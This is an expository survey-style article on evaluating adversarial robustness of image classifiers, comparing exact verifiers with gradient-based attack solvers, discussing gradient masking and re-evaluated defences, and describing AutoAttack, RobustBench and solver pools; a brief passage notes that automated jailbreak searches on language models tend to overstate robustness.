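A network with one input pixel and one ReLU shows how the solver reaches a proven answer. The pixel starts at 0 and can rise by δ, up to 1. The ReLU receives v = 2δ − 1, so v lies between l = −1 and u = 1. The network is wrong once the ReLU's output h reaches 0.6, which happens when v = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, so the true radius is 0.8.

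1. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is easy to solve. The answer is δ = 0.6, with a = 0.6 and h = 0.6, although the real ReLU would output only 0.2 there. The relaxed problem allows everything the real one allows and more, so 0.6 is a lower bound on the radius.
2. Any real adversarial example gives an upper bound. If a gradient solver has already found one at 0.9, the radius lies between 0.6 and 0.9.
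3. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. With a = 0, h is 0 and the network is never wrong. With a = 1, h equals 2δ − 1, and the smallest solution is δ = 0.8. This raises the lower bound to 0.8. The same point fools the real network, so the upper bound falls to 0.8 as well.

The two bounds now meet, which proves that no smaller perturbation exists. With more ReLUs, the solver keeps splitting and discards any case whose lower bound is above the best upper bound. This method is called branch and bound.

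Complete verifiers can always settle the question, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers skip the splitting and rely on a relaxation like the one in step 1. They are faster, but their lower bounds can be loose. On small digit networks under ℓ∞, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best of these bounds was less than half the true radius. If a gradient solver returns 0.10 and an incomplete verifier proves a lower bound of 0.05, the true minimum could be close to either number.

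### Why exact answers are expensive

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs.

The number of unstable ReLUs depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. The other had an average of 546, and the solver took 136 seconds.

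Good values for l and u matter just as much, because they show which ReLUs are stable and tighten the relaxation for the rest. MIPVerify starts with a crude, fast estimate of each range and refines it only where that could help. On the faster of the two networks, replacing l and u with −M and M raised the average time from 3.5 seconds to more than 75 minutes.

Theory suggests that the true minimum is hard to find. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete. The same holds for the other norms and for targeted attacks. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows of a fast method for any NP-complete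 problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a logical formula into a ReLU network that computes it. The network has an adversarial example within the budget exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A solver that was always fast and correct could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

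This is a worst-case result. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that made the proof work, without considering how likely such networks are in practice. The theorem rules out a solver that is fast and exact on every network (unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly), but some networks may still be easy. The theorem also gives no estimate of how far a gradient solver's answer will be from the minimum.

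Trained networks can be much easier to search than the worst case. One of Tjeng and colleagues' digit networks had 400 ReLUs, of which 55 were unstable on average. That allows about 36 quadrillion on/off combinations, but the search examined an average of 87 cases per image. For at least half of the images, it did not have to split the problem into cases. The hardest image took 103,481 cases.

### Early comparisons with exact answers

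Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, checked the Carlini–Wagner solver on ten handwritten digits. They used a network with about 20,000 weights and 72 hidden neurons, and a second version trained to resist perturbations. They aimed each digit at all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 problems for each network and norm. Their exact solver, Reluplex, decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. Starting from the Carlini–Wagner result, they used bisection to narrow the range containing the minimum distance to 0.001.

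Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems on the normal network and 81 on the robust one. On the problems it finished, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were within about 12% of the minimum on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation Carlini–Wagner found.

Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the start of the search, where the gradient led away from the nearest adversarial example. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to find it, but random steps did not help much. When the solver did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too, so nine targeted runs on one image are not nine independent chances of success. For one image of a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the solver's result across the targets.

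Tjeng and colleagues compared robustness verdicts at a fixed perturbation budget. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on handwritten digits for four networks of the same design, each trained for the budget shown.

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 |
| 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 |
| 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 |
| 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest budget and almost ten points too high at the largest. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose true radius was just below the budget. A solver can therefore be close to the minimum on average and still wrongly count many images as robust, if many images have radii near the chosen budget.

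On a much larger CIFAR-10 network, with 107,496 ReLUs, the gap was smaller. At a budget of 8/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 23.48%, and the exact solver placed the true figure between 22.40% and 22.71%. The exact solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images.

### The UG100 comparison

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test of radii, using 2,241 handwritten digits and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they used three small architectures, each trained in three ways: normally, with PGD examples, and with PGD examples plus steps that make exact verification easier. The resulting nine networks per dataset each had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

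On each image, they tried six attacks and random noise under ℓ∞ and kept the smallest adversarial perturbation found. They then ran MIPVerify, using the size of that perturbation as the starting upper bound and limiting the main run to two hours. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

The table shows the average percentage by which the solvers' radii exceeded the true ones across the nine networks. BB is the boundary-following solver of Brendel and colleagues.

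| Solver | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| PGD | 11.0 | 19.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5 | 10.7 |
| BB | 18.5 | 508.7 |
| DeepFool | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| FGSM | 44.4 | 31.8 |
| Random noise | 414.5 | 1,206.8 |
| Smallest result for each image | 4.09 | 2.21 |

(BIM found no adversarial example for about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, so its figure there covers only the rest.)

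The pool was much closer to the minimum than any single solver, so the solvers failed on different images. Removing BB raised the pool's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.21% to 2.54%, even though BB's own average there was very poor.

BB's poor average probably came from its settings, since its error on CIFAR-10 fell to 50.6% with a step size a hundred times larger and far fewer iterations. With faster parameters, the pool as a whole had errors of 4.65% on digits and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, and ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer. More iterations would probably not have removed much of the remaining error, because the slower settings were no better on CIFAR-10.

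Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line that predicts the true radius from the found one. Its R², the share of the variation in the true radii that the line accounts for, was 0.992 for digits and 0.997 for CIFAR-10. A solver that always overshot by exactly 10% would have an R² of 1, because dividing each result by 1.1 would give the true radius. Even when R² is high, the error on a single image can be large.

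The same idea gives an approximate lower bound, using a second line fitted to lie below the true radius for 99% of images. On images not used in the fitting, the true radius fell below this line about 1% of the time, as intended. The bound is a statistical estimate, not a proof, and fitting the line requires exact radii for the same network.

They also report that the pool came within 1/255, one grey level, of the true radius on 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. This measure is less informative than it looks, because FGSM came that close on 69.2% of the images despite an average error of 31.8%. Many of the radii must have been so small that even a poor result was within one grey level.

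The public dataset UG100 contains the heuristic and exact adversarial examples, so anyone with a new solver can measure how far its results are from the true minimum on the same networks.

#### The images without an exact answer

The averages leave out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove a minimum. On average, these were 11.95% of the digits and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the share was about 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. The pool may have done worse on these images, because an image that is hard for an exact solver could also be hard for a gradient solver.

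MIPVerify finished every image in the comparison for three of the CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's error on these networks was between 2.1% and 3.1%, and this low error cannot be the result of leaving out images that MIPVerify didn't finish. This is only a partial check, because these were also the smallest networks in the study, with 1,922 parameters each.

### How far the result carries

Even among these small networks, the error ranged from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on a digit network. Fifteen of the eighteen networks had one hidden layer and the other three had two. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of ordinary images correctly. Deeper networks have many more linear pieces, and so more places where a solver can stop too early. The study cannot show how quickly the error grows with network size.

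The pool did not include APGD or most of the newer solvers. Adding a solver cannot raise a pool's error on the same images, so the pool would do at least as well on UG100 with them included.

Gradient masking is a more serious omission. None of the three training methods is known for causing it, and FAB's failure on AttackBench's model with obfuscated gradients shows how badly a solver can perform when it is present. An average error of 2% to 4% on networks with useful gradients is not evidence of how close solvers come to the minimum on networks with masked gradients.

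The test also covers only ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues did try ℓ1 and found that the Carlini–Wagner solver came within about 6% of the minimum on the robust network, but Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 problems on the normal network. CoVerD is an exact solver for ℓ0, and *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) made it 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest problems. A comparison like UG100 may therefore be feasible for sparse perturbations too.

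### Larger networks

The strongest complete verifier in the 2026 competition was α,β-CROWN. It bounds each layer's outputs with linear functions, which is fast on a GPU, and then splits unstable ReLUs as in branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report its results on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the range that must contain the true robust accuracy. All figures are percentages.

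| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Proven robust | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
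| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (4.99%) undecided. For the wide network at 2/255, it could not determine whether a reported robust accuracy of 74% or 62% was closer to the true value. At 8/255, the range of possible accuracies is narrow enough to reveal an error of two percentage points.

These networks came from certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The undecided share would probably be higher for networks trained only on adversarial examples. It was also higher for a different architecture, the vision transformer. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN left 37.5% of the vision transformer problems undecided. It proved robustness on the other 62.5%, so it found no counterexamples to compare with a solver's results.

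Both sets of figures are about whether inputs are robust at a fixed perturbation budget. They can show whether a solver's robust accuracy is plausible, but unlike UG100, they don't measure how much its radii exceed the true minimum.

Exact solvers can also be wrong, because their proofs may assume different arithmetic from that used by the computer running the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested MIPVerify on networks with hidden behaviour that depends on rounding. In two of the test settings, MIPVerify missed this behaviour completely and wrongly certified a robust accuracy of 97%. Ordinary software errors can also cause wrong answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 such answers.

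## What disagreement does to a robustness figure

For most networks nobody has exact radii to check against, so a published robustness figure depends on what the chosen solvers happened to find. Suppose two solvers return these radii for five images, all of which the network classifies correctly before any perturbation:

| Image | Solver one | Solver two | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
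| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

At a budget of 0.5, each solver fools the network on two of the five images, which gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But solver one succeeds on images 1 and 5, and solver two on images 1 and 2. Together they fool the network on three images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%. The solvers' mean radii, 0.566 and 0.564, are also too close to show this disagreement.

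Two solvers can therefore have equal totals without agreeing on which images they can perturb successfully. The combined figure would be 60% if both had succeeded on the same two images, and 20% if they had succeeded on entirely different ones.

Adding a solver can only lower the robustness figure or leave it unchanged, because one valid perturbation proves that an image is not robust. How much the figure falls depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.4, each solver alone and the two combined give 80%, although their radii differ on every image. The combined figure drops at 0.5 because that budget lies between the two radii for images 2 and 5.

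### Small gaps and failed searches

Some disagreement is harmless, such as the 0.04-point difference that Liang and colleagues found between APGD and PWCF with margin loss on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. The 20-point gap between PWCF's results with its two losses under ℓ∞ is more serious, because a gap that large means one search failed. The higher number is then a poor measure of the network's robustness.

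No fixed line separates the two cases, but past results are a guide. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching PGD from cross-entropy to margin loss typically changes the result by a few percentage points at most. One paper it re-examined had reported success rates of 8.5% with cross-entropy and over 32% with margin loss. The gap arose because that paper's code for PGD did not reduce the gradient to its signs, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that size can vary from about 1 to less than 0.00001, depending on how confident the network is.

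Close agreement between solvers is reassuring only if they are different enough to fail on different images. BIM, PGD and MIM (BIM with momentum) are so similar that if one fails on an image, the other two probably will too.

### Gradient masking

A common cause of large gaps is gradient masking, where adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Suppose a network rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, r, and then has a margin loss of 10r − 6.5. The pixel starts at 0.5, where the loss is −1.5. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move, even though any value just above 0.65 rounds to 0.7 and fools the network.

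Other solvers succeed on this network. If a random search tries 0.56, the loss rises to −0.5, so the search keeps the change and can continue from there to 0.66. A gradient solver also works if it keeps the rounding when computing the scores but ignores it when computing the gradient. The slope is then 10, so the pixel moves up.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced this last technique, which replaces a troublesome operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. They distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

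- The gradient is missing or wrong, because of an operation such as rounding or because of numerical instability.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient from one pass applies only to that random choice. A solver can average the gradients from many passes.
- The defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as a loop that "cleans" the image, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through it.

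Masking can also be accidental. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose code took a logarithm and then immediately undid it. These operations cancelled mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed them and changed the loss, robust accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%.

A network can defeat a solver with one loss and not with another. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran APGD with two losses on 100 images for each of several defences. These are three of the results, as robust accuracy in per cent:

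| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99 | 0 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 2 | 20 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3 | 68 |

Distillation produces oversized scores, which make attacks fail with cross-entropy but not with DLR. Deep Neural Rejection, which has an extra class for suspicious inputs, gives unfamiliar inputs nearly equal scores, so the denominator of DLR becomes tiny and that loss saturates instead. The third defence also rejects suspicious inputs, and APGD with DLR could not get past the rejection. Anyone who had chosen either loss in advance would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one of these defences.

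### Defences that looked robust

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences and lowered the measured robustness of every one. Nearly all of the original papers had tested their defence against attacks designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues made stronger attacks by choosing better among known techniques.

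The table gives some of the results as robust accuracy in per cent. The first three are from Athalye and colleagues, and the rest are from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | 46 | 9 |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 80 | 30 |
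| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | combines the yes-or-no answers of many networks | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48 | 0 |
| Mixup inference | averages the scores for blends with other images | 57 | 43.9 |

(All the budgets are for ℓ∞ and about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where the budget is 0.01. The first row is for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10.)

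Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, gives a robust accuracy of about 50% at this budget. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise that to 80%, but the true figure was at most 30%, so the combination was worse than adversarial training alone. The network used with mixup inference already had a robust accuracy of 42.5% without that defence, so almost all of the apparent gain came from a weak search.

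The ensemble diversity result is the clearest case of a solver's settings inflating a figure, since nothing about that defence suggested gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation, which used ten iterations of PGD, and made one change after another:

| Change | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48 |
| Steps three times as long | 26 |
| 50 iterations | 20 |
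| 250 iterations | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7 |
| BB, a boundary-following solver, on the remaining images | 5 |
| Several more runs of BB | 0 |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations made no further difference. Someone who stopped for that reason would have published a robustness figure of 10%, although adversarial perturbations existed for every image. With roughly three times the budget, Pintor and colleagues reached 0% on 100 images with only 100 iterations of PGD. They also reached 0% with APGD, using either loss.

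Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for two of the nine defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept a robust accuracy of 47%. Both studies chose prominent defences of particular kinds, so their results do not show how often published figures in general are too high.

### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of gradient masking, and Pintor and colleagues turned six signs of failure into automatic tests. The most useful signs from the three papers are these:

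| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| The network still gets images right when the budget is unlimited | A failed search, since adversarial examples certainly exist |
| Random sampling or a gradient-free solver beats a gradient solver | Gradient masking |
| A one-step solver beats a many-step one | The many-step solver is stuck, or its steps are too short |
| The loss does not rise, and the gradient is zero | A non-differentiable operation or rounding |
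| The loss jumps after tiny changes to the image | A random defence or a jagged loss |
| The loss is still rising when the run ends | Too few iterations, or steps that are too short |
| Restarts keep lowering robust accuracy | Runs that end at different local optima |
| Perturbations fool a simplified copy of the network but not the network itself | A search that ignores part of the defence |

Pintor and colleagues test for a jagged loss by evaluating it at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and checking for an average change of at least 10%. They regard a run as unfinished if the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss.

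#### Success at very large budgets

Only the first sign in the table proves a failure. Under ℓ∞ it doesn't require an unlimited budget, because a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then have a robust accuracy above 10%. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at that budget. It cited the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but the accuracy should have fallen much further.

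However, the proof applies only to the large budget. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models with no limit on perturbation size and found that it failed on at least two of ten images for each model. Their conclusion that the published evaluations are unreliable may be too strong, because a solver that fails far from the image may still search well within 8/255. A high success rate at unlimited size also doesn't show that a solver finds small perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Cinà and colleagues under ℓ2, ART's version of BIM had a success rate of 95.7% but an optimality score of only 22.6%.

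#### Gradient-free solvers and random noise

A gradient solver has more information than a gradient-free one, so it should normally do at least as well. Thermometer encoding showed the opposite before anyone had defeated it. Its robust accuracy was 80% under a gradient solver built for it, but 67% under perturbations made for a different network.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags an evaluation when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based APGD and FAB. No flag appears if both kinds of solver fail. Pintor and colleagues caution that this check can miss flawed evaluations, since finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

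Random noise can succeed for reasons other than masking. Tramèr and colleagues lowered one digit classifier's accuracy below 50% by trying a few thousand random perturbations per image. This looked like masking, but the classifier used random numbers internally and got even unperturbed images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so with enough attempts at the same image it would eventually make a mistake.

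#### Restarts and unfinished runs

Gains from restarts are common and do not by themselves mean that something is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating a run from random starting points can raise the attack's success rate by 10% or more. But a robustness figure that is still falling after several restarts is not ready to publish. Once it stops falling, that solver has probably found what it can, but a different one may find more, as BB did with ensemble diversity.

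The tests can be useful even after an evaluation has been repaired. Pintor and colleagues cut the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all model from 67% to 9% by averaging gradients over 2,000 random points. Two of their warning signs still appeared, suggesting that the figure could fall further. Tramèr and colleagues had averaged over 20,000 points on models with the same defence and reduced robust accuracy to almost zero.

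The search may have failed even if none of the signs appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of error but cannot show that a program has no errors.

### Training against one solver

A weak solver can affect the network as well as the measurement, because adversarial training relies on a solver to supply the perturbed images. Liang and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that has a single weight θ and a loss of max(θx, 0)², where the perturbation x lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is x = 1, where the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to θ, so training lowers θ. If the solver stops at x = 0, the loss and its slope are both zero, and training leaves θ unchanged.

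Results for thermometer encoding suggest that disagreement between solvers matters in practice. Its developers trained the network against seven steps of their own solver, and robust accuracy was 80% under that solver. Athalye and colleagues measured 30% with their solver, using the same norm and budget, and attribute the difference to training against a comparatively weak attack.

Liang and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to resist only the patterns of perturbation it was trained on, since each combination of solver, loss and norm produces its own patterns. As evidence, they tested two ImageNet-100 models, one trained on ℓ2 perturbations and the other on perceptual ones. Both had 0% robust accuracy under ℓ1 APGD with a budget of 1,200.

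But the test also changed the norm, which could explain the result regardless of the patterns. An ℓ1 budget of 1,200 allows 1,200 pixel values to change by a full unit each, where the box permits it. That change has an ℓ2 size of about 35, more than seven times the usual ℓ2 budget of 4.7 for these images. The budget was also large by ℓ1 standards. On the perceptually trained model, FAB and PWCF both gave a median ℓ1 radius of about 400, so a competent ℓ1 solver should succeed on most images at 1,200, whatever patterns it produces.

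A fairer test keeps the norm fixed and changes only the solver. Liang and colleagues' own ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 come close to this. PWCF produces more varied perturbations than APGD, at least on ImageNet-100, and is too slow for routine use in training. Adding its results to APGD's lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but the drop should have been much larger if the networks resisted only familiar patterns. Training against a weak solver can clearly leave a network vulnerable to a stronger one, but there is little evidence that training against a good solver protects only against that solver's patterns.

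### Language models

Weak searches probably inflate robustness figures for language models too, where robustness usually means that a model keeps refusing harmful requests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic searches overestimate robustness, because they often fall well short of 100% success even on undefended models, and people searching by hand do better. This makes the unlimited-budget test hard to apply, since failing it is normal. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that success itself is hard to measure. Running the network once shows whether an image is misclassified, but whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Many of these automatic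 judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Such a judge makes the robustness figure too low, while a weak search makes it too high, so unlike robust accuracy for images, the figure is not a reliable upper bound on the model's true robustness.

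## Pooling solvers and reporting whole curves

When solvers disagree, one remedy is to run several and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack does this with four solvers at one fixed budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al.) instead proposes pools of minimum-perturbation solvers, which give the whole robustness curve.

### AutoAttack's four solvers

AutoAttack runs its solvers in this order:

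1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, again for 100 iterations each.
4. Square Attack, for 5,000 queries.

Each solver runs only on the images that survived the earlier solvers, so robust models take longer to test. Under ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 7,566 queries per image on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy and 195 on one with 0%.

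Croce and Hein chose solvers that work differently so that they would not all fail on the same model. APGD looks for any adversarial example within the budget, FAB looks for the smallest one, and Square Attack does without gradients. These are some of their results, as robust accuracy in per cent:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
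| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, model A | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, model B | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, model C | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

(All the budgets are for ℓ∞ and about 8/255.)

On model A, running only APGD with cross-entropy would have given a robust accuracy of almost 90% for a network with no robustness. The same solver worked well on model B, where FAB and Square Attack failed. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four. On the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single solver.

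Pooling adds little when at least one solver works well. On 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of exactly 8/255, pooling all four solvers gained at most half a point over the best one alone. The largest gain was 2.17 points, on model C. Pooling is mainly useful as protection against a solver failing on a new model, because nobody knows in advance which one will.

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

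Even four different solvers may not be enough. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once on the model with k-winners-take-all, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. This led them to add the Square Attack warning described earlier, which has a threshold of 0.2 points.

### One standard test

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, tests every model in a track at the same budget. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 adversarially trained models in four tracks:

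| Images | Norm and budget | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 |

Such a standard is useful because it makes results from different papers comparable. For example, *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to design a network for CIFAR-10 and reports about 40% accuracy against AutoAttack after adversarial training. A reader who assumes the customary budget can compare this with the best AutoAttack figure on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, which is 75.28%.

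The test also takes little effort, since the user doesn't have to choose a step size, loss or number of restarts. This leaves researchers less room to make their own defence look good by testing it with a badly tuned solver. As a further check, the RobustBench team itself runs AutoAttack on submitted models.

These advantages depend on which models the leaderboard includes. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop, because no standard test is known to work on them.

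Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest one. A fixed test also encourages researchers to design defences that resist that test in particular. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other solvers and publishes the lowest figure anyone has found, the "best known robust accuracy", next to AutoAttack's.

The two figures can rank models differently. In April 2026, the first two entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list were the same trained network, without and with an added operation called MeanSparse. AutoAttack measured 42.67% without MeanSparse and 44.78% with it, an apparent gain of about two points. But APGD with a smooth approximation of the operation on the backward pass lowered the figure with MeanSparse to 42.25%. The best known figure without it is 42.66%, so MeanSparse seems to bring no gain. The CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% also uses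 MeanSparse, so its AutoAttack figure may be too high as well.

### Building a pool for the whole curve

AutoAttack gives one point on the robustness curve and doesn't show how much a different set of solvers would lower it. Users also can't choose to use less computation for a rough answer or more for a better one. Scionis and colleagues designed their pools to address these three limitations.

They started with seven minimum-perturbation solvers: PDPGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero, APGD-min (a version of APGD that adjusts its radius within a run) and PDGD (a relative of PDPGD that takes plain gradient steps). Few of these work under every norm, so there were six candidates under ℓ2 but only three under ℓ0 and ℓ∞. They ran each solver once in the ordinary way and once targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. They also restarted every solver except ALMA and DDN five times from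 random points.

Every run lasted 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and the program recorded the best radius after every ten queries. These records let Scionis and colleagues work out what any combination of shorter runs would have found, without running the solvers again.

They then divided a fixed number of queries per image among the runs with a greedy algorithm. It starts with no queries allocated and repeats three steps:

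1. For each run, it considers raising the allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries.
2. It calculates how much each increase would improve the pool's optimality score, averaged over a set of models, and divides the improvement by the number of extra queries.
3. It makes the increase with the best ratio.

If 200 more queries for FMN would add 0.4 points and 100 queries for a restart of APGD-min would add 0.3, the algorithm chooses the restart because it adds more per query. It stops when no queries are left or nothing improves the score. This does not guarantee the best division of queries among the solvers, but there are far too many divisions to try them all.

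Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to construct the pools and held out another 13 for testing, with 1,000 images per model. They built pools of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each an extension of the one before. The largest pools used their queries as follows:

| Norm | First runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs | Solver with the most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | σ-zero, 8,500 |
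| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | APGD-min, 9,000 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | PDGD, 6,100 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | APGD-min, 7,500 |

At least 70% of the queries went to rerunning solvers already in the pool. DDN received no queries under ℓ2, although it had tied for first on CIFAR-10 in the AttackBench ranking. A solver with an excellent average adds nothing to a pool if the other solvers find perturbations at least as small on the same images.

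### Results on the held-out models

Scionis and colleagues compared their pools with AutoAttack by optimality score, which covers the whole curve, and by robust accuracy at the standard budget. The table covers the 13 held-out models, with scores in per cent. The last two columns give the number of models on which the 12,000-query pool did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean score | 4,000 queries, mean score | 12,000 queries, mean score | At least as good, score | At least as good, standard budget |
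|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.94 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.56 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.57 | 10 | 5 |

The pool's clearest gain over AutoAttack is under ℓ2, where it lowered robust accuracy at the standard budget by a further 1.5 points on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the pool, and the 4,000-query pool had already lowered it to 16.8%.

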